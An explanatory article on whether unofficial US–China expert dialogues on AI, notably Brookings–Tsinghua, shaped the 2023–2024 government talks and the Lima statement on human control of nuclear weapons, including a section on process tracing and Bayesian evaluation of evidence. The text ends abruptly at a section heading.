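# Unofficial dialogue and the 2024 US–China AI talks and nuclear human-control statement

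## What did the two governments agree in 2023 and 2024, and what is unofficial dialogue?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and both have nuclear weapons. In 2023 and 2024 their governments began official discussions about the risks of AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials held those talks in Geneva in May 2024. The presidents met again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

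American and Chinese experts had been discussing the same subjects since 2019 without speaking for their governments, and some of them believe their work helped. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, led the American team in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Kahl said that the two teams had found common ground on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch, and he was proud that Biden and Xi later endorsed the principle. The experts' agreement may or may not have influenced the presidents', since both governments had officials, soldiers and interests of their own that could have led them to the same position.

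| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua hold the first round of their unofficial dialogue, in Beijing |
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside summit: Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks: the two governments hold their first official meeting on AI |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
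| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump succeeds Biden as US president |

The date of the first round comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which runs the dialogue on the Tsinghua side. The experts therefore started four years before the presidents did. By January 2025, the experts had met 11 times, in person and, during the pandemic, by video.

The public record of what the presidents agreed is much less detailed. It consists mainly of readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, about addressing the risks of advanced systems through government talks. The Chinese government's website carried an equally brief notice, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment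 (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" and pointed out that nobody had explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

The Lima statement came nine weeks before Biden left office. When a reporter there asked whether the next administration would carry it out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had no assurances of any kind, according to the White House transcript.

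### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats and scholars sort talks between countries into "tracks", according to who sits at the table.

Track I means official talks between governments. In the Geneva talks, for example, serving officials on both sides spoke for their states.

Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and serving officials who attend in a personal capacity. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a guide by the Washington non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites the China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue as an example. Two American research organisations ran the series in turn from 2004 to 2019. Think-tank experts and retired officials discussed nuclear weapons with active officials and military officers.

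Track II means unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is an example. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in the early 1980s, though the practice is older.

The line between official and unofficial dialogue is not always clear. The United States Institute of Peace says that no government takes part in Track II. Yet in 2021 the Chinese project lead in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that an American participant in a different US–China series on AI, which met in Thailand in May 2024, recalled a remark across the table by "a Chinese official". Some closeness to government is intentional. In *Rethinking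 Track Two Diplomacy*, Kaye (2005) counted a dialogue as Track II only if it worked on policy problems and its members had some access to official policymakers, which excluded student exchanges and purely academic conferences. Kaye conceded that such talks resemble what others call "track one and a half".

Kaye also drew on a distinction between "hard" and "soft" Track II. Hard Track II aims to help governments negotiate an agreement. The standard example is the private Israeli–Palestinian talks in Norway that turned into official negotiations and produced the Oslo Accords of 1993. Soft Track II is an exchange of views meant to help each side better understand what the other thinks and why. The US–China dialogues on AI have mostly been soft, so the lack of a draft treaty passed from the experts to the presidents is to be expected and doesn't show that the experts had no effect.

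Governments tolerate private citizens discussing their nuclear weapons with a rival chiefly because they can disown the results. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" in what comes out of such talks. The participants explore ideas, not policies, and a government may take up some of the ideas or none. Edelman added that officials also depend on outsiders because they do not have time themselves for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of every question.

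Christopher Twomey of the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, explained that merely acknowledging a need for official talks can have political implications. The Chinese government had long been reluctant to hold such talks on nuclear weapons because it considered its arsenal too small for the kind of negotiation that Washington conducts with Moscow. Unofficial meetings provided another way to discuss the subject. They also let participants try out a proposal and hear objections before any government adopts it as policy.

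Governments do not always welcome unofficial dialogue. George Shultz, US secretary of state in the 1980s, more than once had his diplomats tell a foreign government that Washington was not involved in a Track II initiative. Peter Jones, a scholar of unofficial diplomacy at the University of Ottawa, quoted Shultz's recollection in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). Shultz feared that such initiatives would confuse other countries about the US position. After leaving office, he came to view them more favorably.

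Deniability makes the value of these talks hard to judge, because a government can disown an idea raised in them or adopt it without saying where it came from.

### Why AI in nuclear command worries both states

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Radars and satellites look for missile launches, other equipment lets the president confer with advisers, and communication links carry orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos. All of these systems have to work during and after a nuclear attack.

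AI could enter this chain at many points well before the launch order, and both states have reason to fear its errors. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists false alarms and missed attacks among the dangers. Having a human make the final decision is only a partial safeguard. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which gets worse under stress and when a leader may have only minutes to decide. Shanahan, a retired US general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has also taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts.

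China also has particular reason to worry about the vulnerability of its weapons. The Chinese government promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on having enough left to strike back after an attack. Many of them are on mobile launchers, which are hard to find, but in 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, two researchers at CISS, argued that AI could help the United States find them. According to Saalman's summary in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), they reasoned that AI could create danger just by making China's ability to retaliate look doubtful, because a government that expects to lose its weapons comes under pressure to fire them early. Shanahan described the same danger from the American side, with submarines as well as mobile launchers at risk. The Chinese researchers also thought that better reconnaissance might give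 leaders more reliable information about a rival's intentions.

In Lima, Sullivan said there was no imminent risk that either country would give AI control of its nuclear weapons. He was concerned about the "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field.

### Three outcomes and four kinds of influence

The official steps are better considered separately because each required something different to happen, though people who credit unofficial dialogue often speak of them as one achievement.

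Officials in Washington and Beijing had to decide that AI deserved a place on the agenda of the leaders' 2023 summit, which was already crowded with fentanyl, Taiwan and military communications. They only had to agree that talking about AI was useful.

The question of how the Geneva talks were conducted concerns the officials' preparation, including what they planned to discuss, what they expected of each other and how well they understood the subject. The meeting produced no joint text to compare with the experts' work. The two governments issued separate accounts, and Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, reported complaints from both.

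For the Lima statement, the two presidents had to affirm a specific proposition. Sullivan told reporters that the governments had not reached this agreement at Woodside. Something therefore changed in the intervening year, and explaining how AI got onto the 2023 agenda is not enough to explain that change.

"Influence" is also too broad to test. Scholars of unofficial diplomacy use the term "transfer", which here means the movement of ideas from an unofficial dialogue into government decisions. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) uses it more widely, for any spread of a dialogue's effects beyond its participants. In Kaye's scheme, participants first come to see a problem differently, then adapt foreign ideas to conditions at home, and only then try to shape policy by taking those ideas to officials. A dialogue may succeed at the earlier stages and get no further. Ideas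 that reach a government can affect it in four ways.

Experts may raise a subject with officials who would otherwise have left it for later or ignored it. One participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the Woodside summit's results without Track II.

Officials may adopt a phrase, definition or principle from a document that experts wrote in an unofficial dialogue. Similar wording in the two documents can be evidence of this influence, though two groups working on the same problem may also arrive at similar words independently.

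*Preparing officials.* Experts may make a subject familiar enough for officials to handle it with confidence. The participant who spoke to DefenseScoop thought AI was so complicated that officials had to become "comfortable" with the topic before they would recommend it to their leaders. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which the Brookings Institution published shortly before the Geneva talks, the organisers wrote that they had worked discreetly partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Jones saw a precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, where some negotiators on both sides had earlier met in Track II. Jones thought those meetings probably did not cause the deal but did "set the stage" for it.

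The most ambitious claim is that unofficial dialogue changed a government's position, leading it to a view it would not otherwise have held. Anyone who makes this claim must first establish what the government thought before. The US government had already stated in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal account of its nuclear policy, that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. If a position changed between the Woodside and Lima meetings, the change must therefore have been mainly in Beijing's view, or in the two governments' willingness to make the statement jointly.

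The four kinds fit some of the three outcomes better than others. The Woodside agreement on AI was so general that borrowed wording could hardly have mattered, so the claims worth testing are that experts raised the subject and prepared officials to recommend it. For Geneva, preparation matters most. Lima is the only outcome to which all four kinds could apply, because the principle the presidents endorsed there was specific enough.

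The outcomes also depended on one another. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) presented the Geneva meeting as a consequence of Woodside. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) opens the passage containing the Lima statement by crediting the two governments' own dialogue on AI and their support for each other's resolutions at the United Nations. If experts did help to put AI before the presidents in 2023, they may deserve some indirect credit for what followed. But once the governments had begun to talk, officials could have reached the Lima statement without further help from Track II.

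## Which experts were talking about AI and nuclear weapons, and how could their ideas reach officials?

American and Chinese experts were discussing AI in several unofficial dialogues before November 2024. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 such dialogues between China and Western countries, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. That count was made about two years after the Geneva talks and may include newer dialogues. In the most relevant dialogue, between Brookings and CISS, the organisers put on record seven months before the Lima statement that their experts agreed humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other groups worked on the safety of military AI, on advanced commercial systems or on nuclear strategy, and there is little sign that any of them made AI in nuclear command a main subject.

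### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, CISS held a special session on AI at the World Peace Forum, an international security conference hosted by Tsinghua University. Afterwards, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and proposed a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled how the dialogue began in Brookings' 2025 webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, where Kahl also spoke.

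The experts met for one day in Beijing that October, one in Munich in February 2020 and one by video in October 2020. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), a pair of essays, describes these rounds. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, led the American team, and Fu led the Chinese one. According to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), the teams went on to meet about twice a year, even when relations between the governments were at their lowest. Two private organizations funded the meetings: the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest.

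Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said at the webinar that talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals at the time. AlphaGo, an AI system, had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and people worried about what similar advances would mean in more dangerous fields. Meserole feared that each government would build military AI without knowing what the other intended, and that a misunderstanding could then lead to a conflict neither wanted. He also thought a new rule was more likely to succeed if the two leading powers worked it out first and other countries adopted it later. He believed the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had developed this way.

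The members kept their discussions confidential until December 2020. Meserole said this reduced the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations at the early meetings built personal relationships that lasted through the pandemic, when the teams could meet only by video.

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other a memo explaining its understanding of a topic. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about AI's "failure modes", the ways AI systems go wrong. An American who believed the Chinese did not understand these failures would expect China to put unsafe systems into service quickly, and might conclude that the United States had to cut corners to keep up. Chinese experts could reason the same way about Americans. Each team learned from the memos that the other knew about the problem, and Meserole said the memos helped members argue against rushing military AI into use.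 But the memos were evidence only of what the experts knew, and Chinese commanders may not understand how AI fails even if Chinese scholars do.

The teams also worked through imagined crises, partly because there were few real cases of military AI to study. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, who wrote many of the scenarios, said they began as simple hypothetical questions to get people away from their prepared scripts. The first set already included AI and nuclear use. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for that and found that it was. She did not identify the countries, so that an accident in the story could have been either side's fault. The scenarios later became games, and at in-person meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Xiao and Zhu listed other subjects, including autonomous weapons, AI in space and the deep ocean,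 and large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

The two sides took turns writing the scenarios. Each tended to write about the dangers it feared most, so Schneider learned something from the differences. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert who took part, remembered that almost everyone kept returning to the need for a human in the loop. The group clearly discussed nuclear use before it published anything on the subject, but it is hard to tell how long before, because neither Schneider nor Lu gave a date for the first nuclear scenario.

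The dialogue's most visible product is a pair of glossaries. Early on, the experts found that they lacked shared definitions, and a working group set out to compare how each country used the important terms. Xiao said the experts were encouraged that the five nuclear powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussion. Xiao and Zhu reported consensus on 25 AI terms, though differences remained over how to distinguish "autonomy" from "intelligence". In the published version, the American and Chinese teams each wrote their own definitions, and Brookings (2024) says that none of the American ones are official.

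The American definition of "meaningful human control" has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to tell whether the action is lawful; and the weapon has been designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher in the working group, said the experts discussed the term to learn how each country's technology and security culture had shaped its view, as well as to look for a common definition.

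Brookings first published its glossary on 30 August 2024, eleven weeks before the Lima statement. The glossary covers command and control in general but has no entry on nuclear command or the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is not a source for the experts' nuclear principle.

### When did the experts agree on human control of nuclear use?

The group first described its work publicly in essays by Fu and Allen in December 2020. Allen listed four subjects the group had discussed: targets that AI-enabled weapons should not attack, proportionality and human oversight, limits on the data used to train such weapons, and the two countries' role in creating international rules. Both teams affirmed that the weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the experts should keep talking. Neither essay records an agreement about nuclear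 weapons.

Fu came closest. She wrote that both sides saw a need for military restraint and that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that do not account for responsibility or risk. A system that advised a leader on nuclear use might fit that description, but she did not mention one. She also reported a Chinese proposal to grade weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to make it clearer where a human was needed.

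At least one sponsor was nonetheless thinking about nuclear command. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute and the editor of *Noema*, which published the essays, introduced them in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. He wrote of a mounting concern about how far AI should enter military operations, "not least nuclear command and control". This was his own description of the problem, and he did not mention nuclear command again when he reported what the two teams had agreed.

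The group left little public record of its thinking on nuclear weapons over the next few years. In February 2024, two CISS researchers, Sun and Liu (2024), named the dialogue in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* as one of the channels that had laid a foundation for government talks, but they did not mention a nuclear principle. The earliest known public record of such a principle is the Brookings Institution commentary *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published on 5 April 2024. According to the commentary, the two sides had "built a common understanding" that humans, not AI-enabled systems, must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

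Three weeks later, Xiao and Zhu published an account of the dialogue from the Chinese side. They wrote that experts on both sides had stressed the important role of humans in managing crises, but they did not mention the understanding on nuclear use. They may have thought it too sensitive, since they also predicted that the coming official talks would probably avoid military AI. The public evidence for the understanding from before the Lima statement therefore comes from the American institute, though the omission isn't evidence that the Chinese team disagreed.

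The experts must have reached the understanding before April 2024, because the commentary covers the previous five years of meetings, but the organisers did not say in which round. The US government publicly committed itself in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop. If the experts agreed before then, the American members were ahead of their government's published policy. If they agreed later, the Americans were repeating that policy, and only the Chinese experts' acceptance was new. The public evidence allows either, but in both cases the Chinese members' agreement is more interesting, since officials in Washington might have taken it as a sign that Beijing would listen to such a proposal.

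The principle covered only the final decision and left open how much AI a state might use in the steps before it. Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher, later wrote in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that a complete ban on AI in NC3 was unrealistic and that the two countries should also consider its possible benefits. He proposed breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps, identifying the risks at each step and looking for limits that both sides could accept. By then there had been 14 rounds of the dialogue.

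### The series that met in Thailand

A separate group met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the Geneva talks. DefenseScoop, which interviewed two American participants beforehand, did not say who convened it. The likeliest answer is INHR, a non-governmental organisation whose president is Eric Richardson. According to the announcement of a UN side event, INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), its multilateral dialogue dates to 2018, and DefenseScoop's sources put the series' first discussion of AI at around the same year. There is also a match in the work. The Americans told DefenseScoop that they hoped to finalise standards for testing military AI in Thailand. Seven months later an international group of experts completed a white paper on exactly that subject, and the summary published as CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence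 Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) directs readers to INHR for the full text. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

A different organisation may have hosted the series earlier. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that when he joined in about 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation, produced a draft code of conduct for military AI after two years of consultation with American, Chinese and other experts. The Centre's description of the project's goal matches the one in the CNAS summary almost phrase for phrase. Either the group changed hosts or some of the same people worked on two related projects.

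It had a broader membership than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Indian and European experts helped write the white paper, and Russians attended some of the earlier meetings.

The two sides spent much of their early work on definitions. Shanahan said they had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until both wrote down what they meant. An American might say "system" where a Chinese expert used a word that translates as "platform", and a correct translation did not show whether they meant the same thing.

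The Americans then tried to get the group to discuss specific cases instead of general principles. In one exercise, an AI-enabled weapon from an imaginary country hit another country's aircraft and killed the pilot. The government that owned the weapon insisted that the algorithm had made a mistake. The participants recognised that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China. A government could make the claim credible only with evidence prepared in advance, such as a record of careful testing. A former senior US official in the group, who spoke to DefenseScoop anonymously, called the exercise an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss principles.

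It led to the question of who should investigate an accident. The former official doubted that China would let American investigators examine one of its weapons, or that Washington would allow the reverse. The group therefore worked on standards that a country could follow in its own investigation and that others might trust, including a promise to keep the weapon out of service until its engineers had fixed the fault. A fuller text of the group's recommendations, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), lists what these standards would have to settle: which incidents call for an investigation, whether it should stay within one country's jurisdiction, how to protect secret information about the weapon, and how much to tell the public. The recommendation is only that governments and international agencies "should consider" establishing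 the standards.

The discussions did not always go smoothly. The former official recalled that a Chinese participant suggested a 75 percent safety level would be enough. When the Americans asked whether a 25 percent risk of an accident was acceptable, he asked what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

AI in nuclear command came up around this series of talks but was not its main subject. Shanahan mentioned it to DefenseScoop as one reason for holding unofficial talks. Of the 22 practices in the white paper, one is for militaries to plan for catastrophic errors, especially in "strategic command and control systems", a term that would normally include nuclear command. The advice covers finding and preventing errors, but not who must decide to use nuclear weapons. The experts completed the white paper the month after the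 Lima statement, so it could not have influenced the statement directly. Drafts could have reached officials earlier, because the American team was in touch with the Pentagon.

### AI companies in Geneva, nuclear specialists in Shanghai

Two other channels are relevant mainly because of their timing. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met privately in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. Firstpost's (2024) summary of the report dated the meetings to July and October 2023, so the second was the month before the Woodside summit. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024) named the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, as the convenor. Governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*.

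The participants reportedly discussed the safe development of more advanced AI, the spread of misinformation and the danger to social cohesion. These are the concerns of companies that build general-purpose systems, and the press accounts contain no evidence that the participants discussed nuclear command. The meetings may have helped make AI safety a respectable subject for the two governments in late 2023, but we would need further evidence to connect the meetings with the Lima statement.

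The Shanghai talks covered nuclear weapons but apparently not AI. American and Chinese delegates met there in March 2024 for the two countries' first semi-official talks on nuclear arms in five years, The Japan Times (2024) reported that June. The meeting revived a series that began about two decades ago and stalled in 2019, when the first Trump administration withdrew its funding, according to Domino Theory. David Santoro, who runs the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, organised the American side. Six Americans attended the two-day meeting, and the Chinese delegation included analysts and former military officers, according to NEXTA's *US and Beijing hold talks on 'nuclear' issue*.

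The published accounts of the meeting were mostly about Taiwan. The Americans asked whether China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over the island, and the Chinese delegates replied that they were convinced China could win with conventional forces. They also said that China did not want a nuclear arsenal as large as the American one. The delegates had the expertise to discuss AI in nuclear command, but the reports don't indicate that they did. This is weak evidence that the subject never arose, because delegates at a closed two-day meeting probably discussed more than they told reporters.

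### How ideas could travel to governments

Before an idea raised in an unofficial meeting can appear in a statement by two presidents, an official has to hear of it, someone inside the government has to think it useful enough to put in a briefing or a proposal, other departments have to accept it, and the other government has to agree. In their own accounts, the experts deal almost entirely with the first step. They do not name an official who took up the principle on nuclear use after learning of it from the dialogue, or a government paper in which it then appeared.

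Contact with officials is best documented for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Xiao and Zhu wrote that both institutes invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and kept them informed of the project's progress. Observers can hear the objections to an argument as well as the argument itself, and judge how strongly the other side holds a view. Departments may ignore the summary reports, but they can also borrow from them and circulate them to people who did not attend.

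Xiao and Zhu were in a position to know, and they published their account in April 2024, before the Geneva talks and the Lima statement, when there was no success yet to take credit for. They put on record that the dialogue informed the Chinese and American governments about its work, but they did not name the departments, date the reports or describe their contents. The dialogue probably told the governments about the nuclear principle in particular, given how important the subject was, but this is an inference.

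Chinese experts can also meet officials in person. CISS (2026) reported that its delegation in Geneva met Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, in June 2026. The meeting was too late to influence events in 2023 or 2024, but it shows the kind of access the institute has.

Debriefings are a more personal version of the same route. Before leaving for Thailand, the American team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices to go over its plans, and it intended to meet them again afterwards to discuss the results. The former senior official told DefenseScoop that people who have left government can also "just go talk to our old colleagues and basically debrief over a beer". Such conversations are easy for officials to have and leave no document, which makes them useful to the people involved and almost impossible for anyone else to trace.

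The debriefings are documented only in part. The evidence for the Pentagon meetings comes from participants who spoke to a reporter before the round, when the follow-up meeting was still only a plan. For the Chinese side, the former official could only hope that "the same thing happens". He or she also assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their ideas to reach the Chinese government and an intelligence report might get them there faster. This is only a guess about how Beijing learns what American experts think, though a reasonable one.

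Publication leaves much better evidence, since anyone can check what the experts said and when. In December 2020, almost three years before the Woodside summit, Fu publicly urged the two governments to begin official discussions on rules for AI. The Brookings commentary of April 2024 made the nuclear principle available to any official. Ryan Hass, a former US official who works on the dialogue at Brookings, wrote on X the day it appeared that he and Kahl had prepared it to support planning for the government talks. *X posts about the U.S.-China track II dialogue on AI*, on the blog Afternoon Tea For You (2024), preserves the posts. But publication does not establish whether the people who prepared the leaders' meetings read the commentary, or learned anything from it that their own staff had not already told them.

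Finally, ideas could reach officials through their former colleagues. Many of the Americans in these dialogues are former officials, including the participant who told DefenseScoop that Track II had helped put AI before the leaders at Woodside. Kahl had served in Biden's Pentagon, and Hass had worked on a state visit by Xi. Former officials know which questions trouble those in government and whom to call, and their old colleagues are more likely to take the call.

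Kahl's career is less useful as evidence that ideas moved from the dialogue into government, because he went from government to the dialogue. He brought the Pentagon's concerns to the experts, and afterwards could reach officials only as an outsider. An expert could have carried ideas into government by taking part in the dialogue and then accepting an official post, but the organisers' accounts do not identify anyone who did so in time to work on the Woodside, Geneva or Lima meetings. Edelman said on the Brookings Institution podcast in 2026 that a Track II dialogue could never claim more access than official talks, and that he hoped it would contribute better ideas.

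Some Chinese participants were already closer to officials. The professor from the National University of Defense Technology who led the Chinese project in 2021, for example, could have passed on an American argument to the military without changing jobs. That makes influence on the Chinese armed forces easier to imagine, but the organisers have not described any case of it.

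## What would count as evidence of influence?

Even if an idea from the experts' meetings did reach officials and help shape what the presidents agreed, an outsider would find that hard to prove. The meetings were confidential and deniable, so governments had little reason to write down what they took from them. Participants have reasons to claim credit, since they believe in the work and need funders to keep paying for it. Officials have reasons to credit their own negotiators, and may also forget that an argument they now find obvious came from someone else.

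Experts and officials may also have been responding to the same events. The political climate matters too, as Rani pointed out in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study of a Cold War dialogue. The conditions that help rival governments agree also affect whether unofficial meetings take place, so the fact that a dialogue came before an agreement is weak evidence that it contributed.

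Ideas can also travel from governments to experts. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson argued that the American scientists who advised on arms control were much less independent than their reputation suggests. Many represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, whose interests shaped their arguments. If the same is true of some experts today, their agreement with a government may only mean that they were expressing its view from the start.

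### Studies of transfer

Research on how ideas pass from unofficial talks to governments is of limited help. Kaye asked how anyone could assess the effect of such dialogues, and found that the literature came mostly from the field of conflict resolution. Much of it concerns Israelis and Palestinians. Cuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared what four initiatives on water and Jerusalem contributed to the negotiations and how their organisers tried to pass on the results. De Vries and Maoz, in *Tracking for peace*, observed that despite the large number of such meetings, scholars had rarely examined their political impact. Their study drew on the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants, who would not necessarily know what happened inside the government afterwards.

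In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Cuhadar and Dayton reported on an effort by people who ran Israeli–Palestinian dialogues to work out what had succeeded. These practitioners shared beliefs about which conditions help ideas reach politicians, but nobody had yet validated those beliefs. According to the paper, the practitioners also did little planning for how to pass their ideas on. We therefore can't assume that a dialogue had an effect because its members were well connected and its timing was good, even though both seem likely to help.

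Researchers also have no reliable success rate for Track II dialogues to start from. Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, thought it was probably impossible to write a definition of Track II that covered every case, and without one it is hard to count the failures. The famous dialogues are known partly because an agreement followed. Governments also won't let researchers assign dialogues to them at random, so the remaining option is to study single cases closely.

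### Process tracing

Political scientists use a method called process tracing for such cases. The researcher lists the possible explanations of an event, works out what traces each should have left, and looks for them. The evaluation website BetterEvaluation recommends a 2011 guide by the political scientist David Collier, who sorted these tests by how much passing or failing them proves.

A "hoop test" rules out any explanation that fails it. If experts gave officials an idea, the experts must have had it first, and the officials must have had some way to hear of it. Passing both tests proves little, because many ideas are old and many experts know officials.

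A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false, such as a dated official memo that recommends a principle to a minister and names the dialogue it came from. Finding such a memo would come close to proving influence, but not finding one would weaken the claim without ruling it out, since most influence leaves no such document.

Most evidence is weaker than a hoop test or a smoking gun. Researchers call it a "straw in the wind" because it slightly supports one explanation but would not be surprising under another. A resemblance between an expert paper and an official statement is usually this kind of evidence. Evidence that passes a hoop test and is also a smoking gun would confirm one explanation and rule out the others, but BetterEvaluation warns that it is rarely available.

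The quality of a piece of evidence can change its category. A memo is a smoking gun only if it is genuine and correctly dated. An anonymous recollection of the same memo years later is closer to a straw in the wind.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Officials might have been moving towards a position on their own but reached it sooner, or with more confidence, because of what the experts told them. Both groups would then deserve some credit. A fair test of influence has to cover what the dialogue added to other causes, as well as whether it was the only cause.

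### How much should each piece of evidence count?

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) shows how to replace these categories with probabilities. Before looking at a piece of evidence, a researcher states a prior, which is how likely an explanation seems. The researcher then estimates how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false. Only the comparison between those two estimates changes the probability. In an appendix to *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (2017), Fairfield and Charman reworked an earlier study by Fairfield that had used the named tests to examine how unequal democracies tax their economic elites.

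The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates about the US–China talks. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, experts discussed an idea and two governments later endorsed it. If the experts had some influence in 300 of those cases, the prior probability of influence is 30%.

Now suppose the expert and official texts match in content. If a match is 90% likely with influence, it appears in 270 of the 300 cases with influence. If it is 80% likely without influence, because sensible people working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer, it also appears in 560 of the other 700. Of the 830 cases with a match, 270 involved influence. Finding a match therefore raises the probability of influence only from 30% to about 32.5%, even though a match is very likely when there is influence.

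A dated official memo crediting the experts is much less common. If one turns up in 30% of the cases with influence and 1% of those without, that is 90 of 300 cases and 7 of 700. Of the 97 cases with a memo, 90 would involve influence, or about 93%.

| What researchers find | Likelihood with influence | Likelihood without influence | Probability of influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching content | 90% | 80% | 32.5% |
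| A dated official memo crediting the experts | 30% | 1% | 93% |
| No memo, with all the files open | 70% | 99% | 23% |
| No memo, with one file in ten open | 97% | 99.9% | 29% |

*All numbers are illustrative, and every row starts from a prior of 30%.*

The last two rows matter for recent events. The absence of a memo is modest evidence against influence when researchers can read all the files, but almost no evidence when nine in ten remain closed.

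The result also depends on the prior. Someone who began at 10% instead of 30% would reach about 77% after finding the memo, but only 11% after finding the match. Strong evidence like the memo brings people with different priors closer together than weak evidence like the match does.

Analysts can also easily count the same evidence twice. If three participants say that officials listened to them, but all three heard this from one colleague, there is still only one source. Ten weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but independent evidence is hard to find in a small circle of experts who read and quote one another.

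Critics have questioned how to do this kind of analysis and whether its benefits justify the work. *Understanding Bayesianism* replies to them and defends the method as a way to strengthen qualitative research. For the US–China talks, precise percentages would suggest more knowledge than anyone has, but it is still useful to ask how surprising a piece of evidence would be if the experts had made no difference.

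### Pugwash and missile defence

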